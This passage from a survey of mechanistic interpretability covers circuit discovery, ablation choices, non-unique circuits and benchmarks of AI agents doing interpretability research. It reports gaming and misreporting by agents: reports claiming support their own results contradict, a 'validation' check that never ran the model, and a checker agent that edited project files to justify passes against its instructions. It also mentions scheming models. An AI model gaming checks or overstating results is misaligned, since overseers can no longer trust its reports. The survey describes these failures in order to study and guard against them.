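A graph that includes every neuron avoids reconstruction errors because it needs no substitute for the model's MLPs. But when Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activations to zero, both kinds of transcoder did clearly better than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a closer result. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the public Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the influence to error nodes than MLP blocks limited to the same number of neurons, but TopK transcoders, another common type, did not.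 Whether features or neurons make better nodes therefore depends on the dictionary and on how many nodes a reader can handle.

### Scores that depend on the test

Ablation replaces a part's activation with another value, and the choice of value affects both which circuit the software finds and how well that circuit scores. In MIB, gradient scoring found circuits for GPT-2's name-choosing task with a CMD of 0.03 when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, 0.29 when they were averages, and 0.30 when they were constants chosen to do as little harm as possible. MIB also used corrupted prompts to score the circuits, which favoured circuits found the same way. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so CircuitKIT reports several checks instead of one score.

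The corrupted prompt also partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to explain why the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how the model knows that a name should come next. Two teams studying "choosing the right name" with different corrupted prompts may therefore be looking for different circuits.

Averaging over prompts can hide large failures. Suppose the full model has a logit gap of 4 on every prompt, while the circuit has a gap of 0 on half of them and 8 on the other half. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it is off by 4 on every prompt. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which real circuits matched a model's average behaviour well but did poorly on individual inputs. Software could easily report the spread along with the average. Attribution graphs avoid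 this problem because each one describes a single prompt, but a graph for one prompt may not apply to the next.

Researchers have also tended to choose tasks with simple rules and short answers, and Sharkey and colleagues report less success with arbitrary tasks. Good results on names and verb endings are therefore weak evidence about behaviours such as deception, where even writing a matched pair of prompts is hard. Grouping text automatically, as Marks and colleagues did, reduces this bias, but the groups depend on the clustering method and may combine several mechanisms.

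### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed task and a fixed ablation, more than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

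Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues searched one network for two XOR algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of these networks had exactly one circuit-based explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted perfectly. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations of both kinds.

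These counts exaggerate the practical problem somewhat. A perfect circuit here could include neurons that do nothing, so many of the 85 may be variants of one another. XOR also has only four possible inputs to check them against. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

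The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts performed the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether this holds for circuits made of features. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The second result is more worrying for an auditor, because two competent teams could submit circuits that support conflicting conclusions about what the model does.

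Whether this matters depends on the purpose. To remove gender from the professor–nurse classifier, Marks and colleagues needed only a circuit whose features led to the right edit. But someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour needs to know about every circuit that can produce it.

Interventions inside a circuit can rule out some of the alternatives. In the network where A and B both copy X, if X = 1 and A is set to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding such single-node tests identifies the circuit in this example.

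The more backups a network has, the harder it is to find missing nodes only by switching nodes off. If three nodes copied X, a circuit containing two of them would pass every test that switched off one node. Software would have to switch off both nodes in the circuit together to show that the third was missing. Switching a node on can be more efficient, because when X = 0, setting the missing node to 1 changes the full network's output but not the circuit's. In real networks, we don't know in advance which nodes back each other up, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) is one recent attempt to account for such interactions in circuit discovery.

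## AI agents that carry out interpretability research

Software can find a circuit, but someone still has to explain what each part does. A fixed pipeline writes explanations from evidence designers chose in advance, such as the text excerpts on which a feature is most active. An interpretability agent, a language model with tools, chooses its own evidence. It proposes a hypothesis, picks an experiment, reads the result, and then revises or accepts the hypothesis.

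Khan and colleagues illustrate this with a small transformer that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. Their agent had to explain the first MLP block. It noticed that the size of the block's output differed between "x" and other tokens, and hypothesised that the block detects "x". To test this, it planned to swap the block's activations between the two kinds of token and see whether the model behaved as if the tokens had been swapped. If the block does detect "x", giving the second position in the example the activation of another token should change the output to 0, 0, 0. A pipeline that only reads examples could have formed the same hypothesis but couldn't have tested it.

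MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, was an early agent of this kind, from 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* credits it with showing that an agent can design its own experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses. MAIA studied vision models, generating and editing images to find out what a neuron responds to. A person had to choose which neuron it studied.

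### Finding features and refining their labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, add a loop that finds the units to study. When a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the system runs groups of prompts through the model, records every feature's activation, and tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. It drops features with only a small difference, and a language model screens the rest, keeping between 0.2% and 4%. The surviving features were significantly more active on text in the right language or subject, but this is an easy test because the search had selected them for that difference. The same procedure, applied to the neurons of a weight-sparse transformer, recovered neurons that OpenAI's researchers had identified by hand, which is a more impressive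 result.

The second loop refines a feature's label. For each candidate label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs the prompts through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. Then it looks at where the label scored worst and writes new labels. For one feature of a Gemma-2 model, the original label mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the text is informal French. If labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports the feature as polysemantic.

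A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando consider this a consistent improvement over one-shot labels. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones, and a random ranking of all five would put a revised label first 80% of the time. The chance level is probably somewhat lower in practice, because the revised labels resemble one another and their scores are correlated; if all four were identical, it would be 50%. Even so, these figures don't show that revising a label usually improves it. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than the label from any single round of revision. With Claude, which was tested on only 60 features, each of the five labels came first roughly equally often. Comparing the original with only the final label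 would be a fairer test.

### Choosing a feature that controls the output

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's choice of feature with an expert's. Each of its 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese or earnings reports, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agent has to find the best feature for the concept among the 131,072 in a public sparse autoencoder. It writes test texts, and a tool returns either the most active features or the activations of features the agent lists. The agent can run any number of rounds before it submits one feature. Tan and colleagues then score that feature and a reference feature based on the Neuronpedia collection, using texts the agent never saw.

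The first of three scores measures how prominent the feature is:

rank score = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert),

where r is a feature's average position when all the features are sorted by their activation on texts about the concept. If the expert's feature is 2nd on average and the agent's is 6th, the score is 50. The second score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from controls, including near misses such as English text about the Portuguese language:

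activation score = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1),

where AUROC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control does. For the third, a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's output expresses the concept:

steering score = 100 × (rating with the feature amplified − rating of the better control) / 4.

The two controls are no steering and steering in a random direction. Activation and steering scores below zero count as zero. The table gives results for the expert features and for four of the ten agents, including the best and worst overall.

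| Feature chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents came close to the expert at telling concepts apart. Kimi K3's features were more active on the concept than on a control about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the expert's. But Grok 4.6's features, the best of any agent's at steering, raised the rating by only 1.3 points out of 4, while the expert's raised it by 2.3.

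The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Their tool measured only activations, so they couldn't test steering before submitting a feature. Some of the expert features, however, came from public presets for steering. The gap is therefore better evidence that activations are a poor guide to a feature's effects than that agents can't find features that steer well. An agent with both kinds of evidence might do better. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that studies both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and saves reusable skills as it works.

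Some failures happened because the agents misread the results they had, not because they lacked tools. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which was a sensible test, but then chose a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). When GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for clinical symptoms, it chose one with an activation of 70 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

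The same models could also reason well. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, it found one that was highly active on sentences about cats, then checked it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature was active on both, which showed that it was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it. Searching more widely didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score but tested an average of only 32 features on 39 texts, while Claude Opus 5 tested 80 features on 78.

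### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Researchers can score an explanation of a circuit only if they already understand the circuit. Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to run known programs, such as counting or sorting, with each step in a known part of the network. The agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It has to assign each of the 163 parts to one of five roles, describe what the part does, and work out the whole circuit's task. It can try up to three hypotheses for each part.

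| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Fully correct descriptions in a Llama circuit | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so the agents clearly learned something about the parts. Their descriptions were much less reliable than their choice of role. The last row comes from a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small transformers, did worst here. It often described a part as causing the answer because the part's activations pointed to that answer, but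 interventions showed that some of these parts had little effect. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that results on small artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary models.

The three proprietary models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test designs the soundest, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Some tests also didn't address the hypothesis. In a circuit that detects spam words, one agent hypothesised that an MLP block combines information from earlier tokens, which an MLP block can't do by itself because it processes each position separately. The agent planned to ablate a neuron and see whether performance dropped. A drop would have shown that the neuron mattered, but not that it combined information.

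Even so, testing improved the explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, accuracy on the overall task fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4.

An agent can also identify a circuit's overall task with hardly any experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the overall task as often as their own agent did (77%), but described the individual parts less well. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without ever loading the network. A high score for naming the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood how the circuit performs it.

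### When agreement with published work misleads

The obvious way to grade an agent's explanation of a circuit in an ordinary language model is to compare it with the explanation that human researchers published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way, using six circuits from the literature. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. For comparison, the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in a single response. A second language model matched the explanations to the published ones. The agent did about as well as the single-response version, and both seemed fairly competitive with the human experts.

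One reason to doubt these scores is that Claude had already memorised some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about GPT-2's circuit for choosing the right name, it listed individual heads by layer and number and described what they do, without running any experiments. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the analysis and most of its explanations used different terms from the published paper. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm much like the published one, although it showed no sign of having memorised it.

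To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop suggests that the agent wasn't answering from memory alone, because scrambling the evidence shouldn't have affected memorized answers. But its accuracy with heavily scrambled evidence could mean either that it partly relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

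The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, that head gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

The paper proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The test swaps the weights that control where the heads attend, then separately the weights that control what they write, and averages the two changes in the output. This average should be smaller for heads that an agent has grouped together than for heads in different groups. On the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, the one-shot version scored −0.08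 and random groups scored −0.28. The test takes little compute and is hard to pass from memory, unless the agent's model has memorised the groups too. However, it checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

### Running the code as well as reading the report

A correct explanation doesn't show that the agent did the experiments it reports, and a confidently worded report may contradict its own results. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a second agent to check for both problems. It reads the plan, code, data and report of an interpretability project, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They applied it to 30 projects. Agents had carried out 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten investigating open questions, and people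 had written the other ten.

In one replication, an agent measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name remained when only the claimed circuit was active. The result was −4.2%, meaning the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name, but the agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. In another project, on how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important.

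In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of Bai's co-authors, describes an even weaker check. An agent's "validation" code looked up whether a node was on the agent's own list of nodes. It never ran the model, so the circuit couldn't fail the check.

More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one failure of reproducibility. This figure overstates the problem, because it includes coding errors that an agent fixed a few steps later, and a project failed a check if any one of three evaluation runs failed it. The checking agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took under an hour, while the reviewers took 2.2 hours on average. When the agent could not run the code, or had only the report to read, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. Each project had only one human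 reviewer, drawn from the team that built the agent, so the human answers are not a very reliable standard.

In early runs, the checker sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted file access and began recording every change, which is probably a better safeguard than a more strongly worded instruction.

### Agents with and without access to activations

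Interpretability agents should be able to learn things from a model's activations that they couldn't learn from its text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models. An agent proposes a cause for the behaviour, then edits the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a model answers a cooking question in an oddly formal tone, and the agent suspects that a legal term in the prompt is the cause. It can remove the term and measure whether the tone becomes less formal. Running the pipeline on real conversations produces thousands of such cases. The researchers use the measured outcomes as the answer key and don't assume that the agent's explanation is true.

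Other agents then had to predict the outcomes of the edits. Some could only read the conversation, while others also had tools for reading the model's activations. The tools made no difference to accuracy. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that activation oracles don't yet give agents a clear gain.

The result is disappointing for the tools, but it concerns only one kind of question. A capable agent can often guess from the text which part of a prompt caused a response, and one activation may hold little information about how the model would respond to a different prompt. Activations could still help when the answer can't be guessed from the text, as with the secret words that oracles sometimes recovered.

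*AuditBench* (2026) offers a way to test such cases, using models with hidden behaviours. Its agents have a default set of tools, and in some conditions they also get an activation oracle or a logit lens (a method that converts intermediate activations into predicted tokens). Comparing performance with and without the extra tool would measure what it contributes. But the agent can't choose how to use the oracle, which always answers the same question about the same 50 prompts at layer 40. A null result could mean that the layer or the question was wrong, and the agent couldn't try another.

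### What the agent is free to choose

The unit of analysis is nearly always among the things that an agent can't choose.

| System | Unit fixed in advance | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Sparse autoencoder features or neurons | Which units to study, test prompts, labels |
| Tan and colleagues | Features in one dictionary | Test texts and the feature to submit |
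| Khan and colleagues | Attention heads and MLP blocks in a given circuit | Measurements, hypotheses and interventions |
| *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | The same | Prompts and experiments with four tools |
| *AuditBench*, with an oracle | Whole activations at one layer | How to follow up the oracle's answers |

An agent can report that a feature is polysemantic or that no feature fits a concept well, but it can't replace the dictionary with a better one. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes an agent that would pick its own tools and level of abstraction, using features for one problem and circuits or weights for another. It would try several methods, predict their side effects and choose the one that corrects the model with the least damage. The paper is a research plan, so it gives no evidence about how well an agent would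 choose.

There is some evidence that agents can redesign the method for finding units. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Claude was told to improve sparse autoencoders on a benchmark of artificial data and left running overnight. Claude raised the F1 score, which combines how many of a concept's occurrences a feature catches with how rarely it is active by mistake, from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, and with occasional advice, it reached 0.97, the same as supervised probes. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 dictionary-learning paper, which Claude found by itself and turned into a new encoder. In a reply to the post, Bussmann reported that a group of Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task with a different method, which removes any active feature that isn't contributing meaningfully to the reconstruction.

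These gains are large for so little human work, and they show that agents can improve a unit-finding method when they have a good score to optimise. Software can compute the score here because the data was built from known concepts, which can be compared with the features. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model. F1 also measures only whether a feature is active on the right inputs, so a dictionary could score well even if its decoder directions were wrong.

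Agents that try many ideas can also mistake luck for progress. Suppose an agent tests 200 changes that have no real effect, and random variation shifts each score by about 0.002. The best change will typically appear to improve the score by more than 0.005. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.88 to 0.97, but it could explain some of the later steps in a long search. A test set that the agent never sees would reveal this.

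Checking a new unit is harder than checking a new label. A bad label can fail when it has to predict the activations of a unit that the agent can't alter. An agent that designs its own units can change what the label has to predict. For example, it could optimise directions to be easy to describe, as Bills and colleagues did, whether or not the network uses them. Reconstruction error and sparsity don't solve this problem, because different sets of units can do equally well on both. An intervention can show that a unit affects the output, but many poorly chosen units also affect it.

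### Can interpretability research check itself?

Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and computing power, and they are cheaper and faster than those in most other sciences. The tools already exist, and an agent can test many claims directly by intervening on the network.

The essay *Prospects for Alignment Automation* turns this into an argument that AI will be able to automate even the invention of new interpretability methods. One agent would study a model and produce some representation of it, with no restriction on the units. A second agent would use that representation to solve prediction tasks that the first had never seen. The reward would be

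reward = average over unseen tasks of R(accuracy gained, computation saved),

where both gains are relative to the second agent working without the representation. One task might be to estimate how well a model would perform after someone had searched for the best possible prompt. Checking the answer takes a lot of computation, but no human judgement. With enough such tasks, the first agent could do well only by finding structure in the model that is useful for many purposes. The essay predicts that AI will automate this kind of research between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence.

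This test avoids the main problem with checking units, because nobody has to define a good unit in advance. It also rules out some easy ways to cheat, because the agent can't tailor its method to tasks it hasn't seen. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment is a rough version of the test that uses measured behaviour as the answer key. The activation-reading tools would have received no credit for accuracy.

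A search that earns a high reward might still not produce an explanation that people can use. The essay gives a 35% chance that the search leads to something like better circuits or features, and only 5% that it leads to a full account of the network. It gives 25% to a collection of task-specific tools with no common level of analysis, and 15% to methods that predict behaviour best without looking inside the model. In either of the last two cases, the search would have earned a high reward without finding units that advance anyone's understanding.

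The essay also warns against using a language model's judgement as the reward, because an agent would learn the judge's biases. Many current systems depend on such judgements, as do most of the measures that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use to rank labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent has already shown how this can go wrong, by neglecting experiments that didn't raise its score. Barez and colleagues add that models may report mainly positive results or tailor explanations to what the user seems to want, and that polished reports encourage too much trust. They recommend that experts review a random sample of an agent's explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones have passed automatic checks.

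The case for automation is strongest when an agent must predict a measured result that it can't influence, such as the effect of an ablation on new prompts. It is much weaker when another model judges whether an explanation sounds right. Some of the questions that matter most for safety ask about things that can't easily be measured. The essay gives the example of a model that schemes towards a long-term goal. If the goal extends far beyond any text used to develop the method, there is little reason to expect the method's units to represent it.
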